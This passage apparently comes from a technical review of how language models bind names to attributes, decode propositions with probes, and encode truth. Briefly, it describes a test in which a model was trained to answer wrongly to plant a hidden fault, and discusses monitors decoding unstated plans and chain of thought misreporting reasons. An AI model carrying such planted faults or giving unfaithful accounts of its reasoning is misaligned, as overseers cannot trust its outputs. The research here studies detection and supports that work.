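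With 20 clauses in the list, the positional mechanism's influence followed a U-shaped curve. It almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the one it pointed to, so the model seemed to locate the position only approximately.

In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Their balance depended on word order within a clause because of the backward-only rule. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must find "Tim", but the activation at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes later, so a lexical search for "tea" would fail to find "Tim". The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieve it when "tea" appears in the question. As this predicts, the reflexive mechanism mattered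 most when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism when it came last.

The reflexive mechanism might not be real, since an activation that points to "pie" and one that contains "pie" would lead to the same answer. To distinguish them, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text did not mention. Copying the activation from the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation was therefore a pointer, and the first text contained no "cod" for it to point to.

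Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressed the combination as a formula for the score of clause i:

Y(i) = w N(i; p, σ(p)²) + u(l) [i = l] + v(r) [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ(p) is greatest in the middle of the list. The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise, and w, u and v are learned weights. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to Gemma-2-2B's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the clauses as equally likely.

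The overall pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The U-shaped curve comes from patches that made the mechanisms point to different clauses, so it does not mean that these models usually fail in the middle of a list. When the researchers made the positional pointer match the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose the right clause.

### Two people at one token

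The mechanisms described so far keep each person's information mainly at the tokens that describe that person, but activations at later tokens can also contain it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined texts that describe eight characters in four sentences each. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience, without naming it. They took activations from the full stops at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B.

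A model might represent "this person is brave" differently from "the previous person was brave". To allow for this, the researchers trained four linear classifiers together, with a router for each character that decided how much weight to give each classifier. The predicted probabilities for character e's trait at token t were

p(e, t) = softmax(Σ α(e, t, k) z(k, t))

where z(k, t) is the list of scores that classifier k gives to the 15 traits, α(e, t, k) is the router's weight for that classifier, and the sum runs over all four. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

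One classifier came to specialize in the current character and another in the previous one. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents the same trait along nearly orthogonal directions depending on whether it belongs to the current or the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey call these two representations "slots". The classifiers predicted traits almost perfectly for the current character and still well for the previous one, but much worse for characters further back, except the first in the text.

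The model uses the two slots to answer different questions. The researchers gave it lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and patched activations at either Alice's tokens or Bob's. Information about Alice at Bob's tokens affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" A related experiment added a vector at Bob's trait to change the information stored there about Alice's trait, which made the model more likely to answer that neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

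Explicit questions about one person gave a different result. When the model had to say whether anyone was tall, or name the tall character, patching Alice's tokens changed the answer. Patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although a probe could decode Alice's trait from them. A probe could therefore find the right proposition at a token the model does not use to answer that question.

Some sentences seem to require one token to carry two claims. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and had them immediately complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares". "Food" belongs to two claims, that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it, and the model must keep track of who does which. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B,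 often failed. A model could score 75% by recording one claim at each object and guessing the other, so that score would not show success.

Most models were almost perfect when each claim had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each claim at a different name. This supports the idea that storing two claims at one token is difficult. But the original sentence is also grammatically rarer than either alternative, which may explain some of the errors.

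Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models from their companies in the comparison, succeeded most consistently. The researchers could not tell how. These models might combine each person and verb into a single vector, keep the two claims in separate slots, or store one claim at "food" and the other at the full stop. The last method would avoid the limit because no token would have to store both claims.

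### Stored whole or assembled when needed

If a model stored whole claims, it would have to revise them when the situation changed. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests whether models do this, using a text about boxes. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the contents of Boxes R and S, and asks what Box R contains. A model could update its record right after the swap, pairing Box R with the sock, or it could keep the original pairings and apply the swap only when the question arrives.

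The evidence favours the second option. In Gemma2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt. If the model had rewritten its record, that information should have passed through an updated representation of Box R. The researchers also patched the full stop after the swap instruction and, separately, the end of the question. Patching the full stop affected answers about only one box, while patching the end of the question had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three. The model apparently registers the swap when it reads it but computes most of the result later.

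Oh and Demberg traced this process to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads, which achieved 89% accuracy on their own. Some of these heads act as pointers. When the researchers changed the binding ID in the pointer heads' queries, the ID they attended to most switched in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the keys to match largely cancelled the effect. Llama models also applied the swap late, but their pointer heads depended more on the keys than on the queries.

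*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for texts with several changes. The models in the study gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating a record of the situation step by step. As part of this shortcut, they handled the removal of an object by attaching a general "suppress this" tag to it, which led to errors that the researchers could predict.

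The activation at an attribute comes closest to holding a whole claim. At "physicist", it can contain the job, a label for Laura and a label for the relation. But a label such as "second person" refers to Laura only in this text. Feng and Steinhardt showed this by moving a place's activation from one text to another. The model assigned the place to whoever had the same label in the new text. If the activation had held the whole proposition, the model should still have assigned the place to the original person.

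The lexical mechanism complicates this, because a search for "Laura" can succeed only if the activation at "physicist" identifies her by more than a number. More of the claim may therefore be stored in one place for longer lists. Though the multiple-choice task is a clear exception, most of these results still suggest that models store labelled parts and assemble the claim when a question requires it.

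### Beyond short templates

Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial texts. Feng and Steinhardt mainly used two or three name-attribute pairs, with names and attributes of one token each. Prakash and colleagues' stories had two characters, and they analysed only stories the model had answered correctly. Oh and Demberg's main experiments had three boxes and one swap. Sentences that repeat the same form make "first" and "second" unusually convenient labels. Ordinary prose may mention someone long before giving their job, or mention several people without ever giving their jobs.

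Gur-Arieh and colleagues relaxed these conditions by varying the wording of each clause at random and inserting filler sentences that mentioned no people or objects to remember. They still found the same three mechanisms, but as the filler approached 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. Positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. This could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

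Dai and colleagues still found the grid after they used a language model to write more natural versions of their texts. But in a collection of real documents, they could detect it only where the text resembled their training examples.

It is also unclear how models label attributes that span many tokens. In one of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks, each attribute was a biography, typically a sentence long, from which the model had to infer the person's occupation. Replacing the activations at the names worked as expected, but replacing the activation at the first token of a biography did not transfer the occupation. They did not replace the activations at the biography's other tokens, so the result does not show whether all of those tokens carry the person's label or only some do.

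## Decoding whole propositions with probes

If a model labels which job belongs to whom, a researcher who could read the labels could write out what the text claims. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a broader project of this kind in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He wants to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes (attitudes towards propositions, such as belief and desire).

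Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to tell which proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the proposition is known, the system's attitude towards it may not be. A system that represents the outbreak of a war might believe that one has started, want one to start or suppose it for the sake of argument.

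Chalmers's central challenge to researchers is to build a thought-logging program, which takes a description of an AI system's computation and lists the system's attitudes over time. In a sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. No log could be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A practical log would cover only the attitudes active at the time, or the most important ones.

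The project goes back to a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them. Nobody has all those facts about a human being, but researchers can record nearly everything that happens in a neural network. However, they lack a theory of which computational facts make a state a belief about, say, Paris. According to Chalmers, the main theories are based on information (what a state correlates with), use (what it causes) or, increasingly, both. Researchers can test for information with decoding experiments and for use with interventions.

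### How far existing methods go

Chalmers finds something useful in four current methods, but none comes close to a thought log.

- **Causal tracing**, the noise-and-restore method that Meng and colleagues used, can locate a fact such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and a related technique can edit the fact. After an edit that moves the tower to Rome, a model advises people to fly to Rome to see it, but does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only one fact at a time, which the researcher must choose in advance.
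- **Probes** usually need separate training for each proposition, on examples whose truth the researcher already knows. They suit belief-like states, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals.
- **Sparse autoencoders**, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, can reveal concepts that nobody specified beforehand. But there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature.
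- **Chain of thought**, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, already comes in sentences and can mention goals and probabilities. However, it often misreports why the model gave its answer, and it leaves a great deal out.

### Objections and replies

Some critics hold that AI systems have no beliefs or desires, because these require consciousness, understanding or a mind. Chalmers replies by proposing "generalized" attitudes that require none of these. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, whether or not it has a mind. Attitudes in this thin sense could still help people predict what an AI system will do.

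In the lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems people chat with have at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Interpretivists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation attributes to it. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines quasi-belief the same way, but only as a stipulation, not as a theory of what belief is. The stipulation avoids the dispute about minds but leaves open whether models believe anything in the ordinary sense.

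Another objection is that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology and may not suit AI. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace them with more precise ones, but doubts that anyone can explain humans or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. A purely algorithmic explanation could in principle predict everything a system does, and Chalmers grants that it will often predict better. But people would struggle to follow it, and it would not give the system's reasons.

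Models also make many mistakes and change their answers when a question is reworded. Chalmers points out that people are often wrong too. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief, while one whose answer depends on the wording may have no settled belief.

The content of a thought may also depend on the thinker's surroundings. On a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers was not H₂O, the word "water" would refer to something else, even for someone whose brain was in the same state as ours. If so, a model's activations alone would not determine what its thoughts are about. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which depend only on the system's internal state.

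*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an older problem for thought logging. If interpretivism is right, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might fit a system's behaviour and internal organization equally well. There would then be no unique log to recover, and a log's contents would depend on the interpreter's choices. Defenders of thought logging must either reject interpretivism or justify stricter rules for choosing an interpretation.

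This problem matters less when a researcher is only trying to recover the claims in a short text and can check the result against it.

### From names and jobs to statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) made the most direct attempt at that narrower task in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They worked mainly with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, so it makes six claims. The texts draw on fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods.

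A separate probe for every possible claim would be impractical, since there are more than 4,000 combinations of a name and an attribute. Feng and colleagues instead trained one probe for each of the four lists, which they call domains. The probe has a direction u(v) for every value v in its domain, such as "nurse". To find this direction, they averaged the activations for "nurse" at layer 20 and subtracted the average over all occupations. At each token, the probe computes

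score(v) = u(v) · z

where z is the token's activation. It reports the value with the highest score, or nothing if no score exceeds a threshold.

For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the name probe should output "Greg" and "Laura" at their tokens, and the occupation probe should output "nurse" and "physicist" at theirs. The algorithm then computes a similarity score for each pair of name and occupation, which measures how strongly the model has bound the two. The scores might be as follows (these numbers are invented).

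| | nurse | physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Laura | 0.3 | 0.8 |

For each attribute, the algorithm picks the name with the highest score. "Nurse" goes with Greg because 0.9 is more than 0.3, and "physicist" goes with Laura because 0.8 is more than 0.2. Since both attributes came from the occupation probe, the output is

WorksAs(Greg, nurse)

WorksAs(Laura, physicist)

The relation comes entirely from the domain. Any country gives "LivesIn", any occupation "WorksAs" and any food "LikesToEat", and no probe examines the verb.

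### Estimating the binding subspace

The similarity scores should depend on the binding ID vectors, the labels that tie a name to its attribute, and ignore the meanings of the words. Researchers therefore need to know which directions in activation space carry the labels. They could learn these directions from examples of bound and unbound words, but might then find only the labels that occurred in those examples. Feng and colleagues instead measured how the model responds to small changes in its activations:

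1. They took texts such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." and moved the two names' labels to the midpoint between them. They did the same for the countries. The model could no longer tell who lived where and had to guess.
2. They added a small vector x to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Bob's. They also added a vector y at "Laos" and subtracted it at "Peru".
3. They asked where each person lived and averaged the probabilities of the two correct answers. Call this average F(x, y). With no changes, F(0, 0) = 0.5.

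Changing only the names should leave the model guessing, because the two countries would still have the same label. F should rise only if x and y create matching labels. The researchers therefore calculated the joint effect of x and y, which is the mixed second derivative of F:

H(a, b) = ∂²F / ∂x(a) ∂y(b)

Here a and b are coordinates of the two vectors. The resulting matrix, H, is part of what mathematicians call a Hessian. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks H into pairs of directions and ranks them by strength. The 50 strongest directions for names, out of 5,120 dimensions, form the binding subspace. If u(k) is one of these directions and s(k) is its strength, the similarity between the activations at tokens i and j is

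sim(i, j) = Σ s(k)² [u(k) · z(i)] [u(k) · z(j)]

The score is high when both activations point the same way along the strong directions. The researchers used activations from layer 15 for this step because they thought a name and its attribute carried the same label there and the labels diverged in later layers.

To check whether the model uses the subspace, the researchers took texts about three people and swapped only the part of two names' activations that lies in it. The model then exchanged those people's countries. The swaps worked even for the third person, although the subspace was estimated from texts about two people. A subspace found by training on successful swaps between two people did not allow swaps between the second and third person.

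### Accuracy on stories and translations

The probes learned their directions from texts that followed a simple template. Feng and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite such texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They compared the probes' outputs with the model's answers to direct questions about each person, restricting those answers to the same lists.

Exact match is the share of texts for which a method produced all six correct statements and no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit. It is the number of statements in both the decoded and the correct sets, divided by the number in either. If one of six decoded statements is wrong, the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

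| Text | Exact match, asking | Exact match, probes | Jaccard, asking | Jaccard, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
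| Spanish, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

On stories, the probes got most statements right but often made at least one mistake per story. Many of these mistakes were in recognizing the words rather than pairing them. The food probe found the right foods in 85% of stories and 58% of translations. If the four domain probes made errors independently, all four would be right in about 68% of stories and 35% of translations, not far above the exact-match scores.

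The binding subspace was still essential. When the researchers replaced it with a random subspace, the Jaccard index on the templates fell to 0.33, which is the score for finding every word but getting half the pairings wrong.

However, the researchers chose the domain probes' thresholds using some stories and translations, so the probes were not trained entirely on templates. This probably helped on the harder texts.

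Extra words between a name and its country did not reduce the probes' accuracy, but word order sometimes did. The hardest texts introduced Alice and Bob as friends and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right in only 44% of these texts, compared with 25% for random pairing. In most of the failures, they assigned both countries to the same person.

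For example, if Greg's score for "physicist" in the table of invented scores were 0.85 instead of 0.2, the algorithm would give him both jobs. Requiring a different person for each job would fix the mistake, since the correct pairing has a total score of 1.7 and the reverse pairing only 1.15. Such a rule raised accuracy on the difficult texts from 44% to 76%.

### When the model's answer contradicts the text

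The last four rows of the table come from two tests in which the model's answers did not fit the text. In one, the prompt began with "Always answer the opposite." This ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. In the other, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, as an attacker might to plant a hidden fault. None of the model's answers then matched the text, while the probes' Jaccard index fell only from 0.78 to 0.68.

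A third test used texts that stated the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes contrary to gender stereotypes about those occupations. Both the model's answers and the pairings in the binding subspace were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but this bias was much smaller in the pairings. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model binds the words, and some when it answers.

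Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully, but the probing results alone do not establish this. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which also probes for pairings on trials where the model answers wrongly, cautions that a successful probe does not identify why the model chose the wrong answer. The swapping experiments do show that the model uses the binding subspace, but only for ordinary texts, without misleading instructions or training.

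These tests are also easier than the problem that safety researchers most want to solve. Anyone could have found the model's errors by comparing its answers with the text. A monitor would be more valuable if it could decode the model's inferences or plans that the text did not state.

### What the probes cannot express

The probes' output can only be a list of statements that each link one name to one attribute. Given "Greg is not a nurse", the probes could detect "Greg" and "nurse", pair them and output that Greg is a nurse, because the output format has no place for "not". They could make the same mistake with "Laura thinks that Greg is a nurse", which does not say that Greg is one. The format cannot express "Every nurse likes pizza", because that sentence contains no name. Feng and colleagues did not test sentences like these, so the model may well represent these distinctions somewhere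 that the probes do not read.

The texts were also short. In texts with three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second and third, even though swapping their labels worked. The researchers suggest that the 50 directions include some unrelated to binding, or miss some that are involved in it.

Chalmers considers the method progress because it uses the structure of propositions, so one set of probes can produce many different statements. But it is still far from open-ended, so Chalmers suggests combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders, which would supply the concepts without a fixed list.

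### Adding relations and roles

The grid that Dai and colleagues later found in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B records which person and which relation each attribute belongs to, with a number for each. A decoder that read both numbers could distinguish the city where Jose was born from the city where he lives, which probes based only on domains cannot do.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, decode the relations themselves. Their texts describe networks of people or things, such as "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher." The polar probe multiplies the difference between two activations by a learned matrix B:

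δ(i, j) = B(z(i) − z(j))

The length of δ should show how closely i and j are connected in the network, and its direction should show the type of relation. Each type, such as "follows", has its own learned direction.

The arrow's direction can represent roles. Because δ(j, i) = −δ(i, j), exchanging the pilot and the teacher reverses the arrow. Rewording the sentence as "The teacher is followed by the pilot" should leave the arrow unchanged, and the training texts mixed active and passive forms at random. The sign reversal also creates a problem for mutual relations. If Ann loves Ben and Ben loves Ann, the arrow would have to point both ways, and the two relations cancel to zero in the training labels.

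Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe on five topics: social interactions, spatial layouts, the order of variables by size, family trees and metro maps. In Llama3-8B, it worked best around layers 12 to 15. The structure it predicted correlated with the true structure at about 0.8 for which things were connected and 0.5 to 0.7 for how they were related. Probes trained on a network with random weights scored close to zero.

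The scores fell slightly with new wordings for the relations and more with new names, but stayed well above chance. Larger networks lowered the scores even more. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two people or stations more than halved the score for relation types. The texts never stated that a relation did *not* hold, so the study did not test negation.

The researchers also added the learned directions to the model's activations, which changed the probability of a correct answer, so the model seems to make some use of this structure. But they read the activations from a list of names placed after the description, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" The model might have formed the structure only when it reached that list, rather than while reading the description.

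*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) approaches roles through an older idea, the tensor product representation. It stores a sentence as a sum of words multiplied by their roles:

x = Ann ⊗ subject + loves ⊗ verb + Ben ⊗ object

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. A linear operation for the subject role can extract "Ann" from the sum, and another for the object role can extract "Ben". Since linear probes are linear operations, the study could build subject and object probes from a single such encoding. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained separately for each role, which suggests that the separately trained probes rely on the same representation of each word and differ mainly in the role they extract. The similar accuracy does not show that the model itself retrieves words this way.

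### Decoding a claim or a belief

Feng and colleagues describe the decoded statements as the model's beliefs about the text, but their probes do not distinguish belief in a claim from other attitudes towards it. The probes could decode the same pairing of Greg with "nurse" from a story that began "Imagine that Greg is a nurse".

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make a similar objection to probes in general. They contrast belief with acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for some practical purpose. During a trial, for example, a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true from false statements could succeed whether the model believes the true ones or only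 accepts them, so Friedman and Duede recommend observing how a model behaves when the evidence and the stakes change.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden variable that any single answer reflects imperfectly, and compares responses to 16 prompts that ask for different judgements or decisions. For the most capable models, one hidden variable per question was enough to reconstruct the responses with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This consistency makes belief useful for predicting what those models do, at least in decisions like those studied. But the hidden variable is a statistical summary of behaviour, so finding it does not show where in the activations the model represents the proposition.

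## How models mark a statement as true or false

A statement such as "Paris is not in Spain" can be true or false, but its individual words can't. If a model's activations at the end of a statement depend on whether it is true, the model must have combined at least some of the words, though not necessarily all of them. For example, a model could predict that "Paris is in Spain" is false just by detecting that Paris and Spain don't belong together. A truth signal also contains much less information than the statement. "Paris is not in Spain" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true, so the signal can show that a model has evaluated a claim but not which one.

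### Finding a truth direction

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. To find one by difference of means, a researcher records the activation at the full stop of each statement in a labelled set, averages the true and false statements separately, and subtracts:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The researcher scores a new statement by subtracting the overall average from its activation and taking the dot product of the result with θ. A positive score counts as "true".

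Marks and Tegmark recommended this method in 2023 over logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the training examples. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression may tilt the probe's direction away from that feature.

The directions transferred between topics. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

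To test whether the models use such directions, Marks and Tegmark asked them to label the Spanish statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added θ to the activations at the end of each false statement, where their patching experiments had found an effect, and subtracted it from those at the end of each true one. In the table, a score of 0 means this changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as it normally labels statements with the opposite truth value. All the directions come from differences of means.

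| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Text with likely or unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could therefore change how a model judged Spanish vocabulary. Logistic regression gave a much weaker result in the 13B model, at 0.33 and 0.52 for the city statements with and without "not". A probe trained on the number comparisons was accurate in the 13B model, but intervening with it had only a weak effect.

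### Two directions for negated statements

A statement like "Paris is in France" is true if it names the right country, but adding "not" makes it true only if it names the wrong one. A probe that only detects the right country will therefore classify "Paris is not in France" as true. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) credits Levinstein and Herrmann with showing that an earlier truth classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones.

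Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation at a statement's full stop as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

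Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, with the invented values μ = (0, 0), t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction t_A = t_G + t_P = (2, 3). The last three columns of the table give each statement's score along the three directions.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | t_G | t_P | t_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 4 | 9 | 13 |
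| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | +1 | (−2, −3) | −4 | −9 | −13 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | 4 | −9 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | −4 | 9 | 5 |

The score along t_P is positive for both statements about France and negative for both about Spain. In statements of this kind, t_P tracks whether the city and country match, whether or not the statement contains "not". To separate true from false along t_G, the model has to combine the match with the negation, so t_G is much better evidence that the model has evaluated the whole statement.

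The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong. Its score for a true negated statement is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

which is 4 − 9 = −5 in the example. If t_P were shorter than t_G, the same probe would get negated statements right. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a simple recipe to separate the two directions. It finds one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones, then takes their sum for t_G and their difference for t_P.

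Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B on five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction, t_G, was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was wrong about nearly all the negated ones. A classifier built mainly on t_G reached 94% accuracy on new topics, about the same as logistic regression. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither method had seen in training, the classifier scored 75% and logistic regression scored 70%.

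### How the signal changes with depth

The balance between the two directions shifts through the layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes consistently ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked the negated statements correctly.

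At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and after that t_G explained more. This is roughly what the formula predicts. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. These models seem to first detect whether the city and country match, and then account for "not" several layers later.

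The general direction does not extend to every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested claims about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations also did poorly on arithmetic with three. So there is little sign that a model uses a single truth marker for every claim it can evaluate. However, the longer lists also make the sentences longer, which could account for some of the drop.

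Even for simple facts, the directions that separate true from false statements changed when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. In early and middle layers, these directions were almost at right angles to the ones found for statements without the question. A probe fitted to one kind of prompt may therefore fail on the other.

Models also represent "not" in a way that affects their behaviour. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a negation direction from English and applied it in four languages. Adding it flipped the polarity in 48–100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removing it did so in 77–99%. Models have more trouble applying a negation to the right claim. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested seven models on inference problems containing "did not". Three scored above 85% on every test, but the other four scored below 60%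 on problems where the assumption and the conclusion described different events, which can't be solved by checking both for "not".

### When answers ignore the signal

A model's answers can be much less accurate than those of a probe trained on its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six base models, which are trained only to predict text, and the versions their developers trained further to be assistants. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock also trained probes on the activations at the last position of the prompt.

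The measure was d′, which is 0 for guessing, negative when a judge tends to rate false statements as truer than true ones, and at most 4.54 here. The probes scored 4.54 in all six base models, but the scores for the models' own answers varied widely.

| Model | Answers, base model | Answers, final assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
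| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The scores for the Gemma base models are less reliable because those models assigned most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False". In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true.

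Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the statements and that fine-tuning changed how they turned it into an answer. But the perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Laubrock trained these probes on negated statements alone, where a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe could score perfectly by detecting mismatches, even if the model had not taken "not" into account.

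A stricter test is to train a probe on plain statements and apply it to negated ones. On average, the probe scored false negated statements higher than true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in Apertus. In both models, the direction that separated true from false plain statements mostly tracked whether the city and country belonged together. After fine-tuning, d′ rose to +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped these models combine the negation with the fact, as well as use the result.

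Activation patching supports this for OLMo 2. Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at selected tokens. At layer 12, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens produced 82% of the improvement. The share was still 75% when the statement came before the question in the prompt, so the fine-tuned model encoded negated statements differently from the base model even before processing the question about their truth.

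In Apertus, the statement's tokens never accounted for more than 23%, while the tokens after it accounted for 96% at layer 10. Apertus seems to combine the fact and the negation mainly when it prepares its answer. So the same improvement can come from a better record of the claim or from better use of its parts later.

### How a truth direction could arise

Much of the text that language models learn from is false, so it is not obvious why they would separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that they do so because false statements tend to appear together. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

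They checked this in news articles where annotators had labelled whether each mentioned event had happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

The researchers then trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Whether the first attribute is correct therefore helps the model predict the second.

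Suppose the subjects are countries and the attributes their capitals. At the first attribute, attention adds together what the model has learned about both tokens. The subject "France" contributes a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts "France". The attribute "Paris" contributes the country it belongs to, "France", and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". If all these contributions have length 1, the totals are

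France, Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

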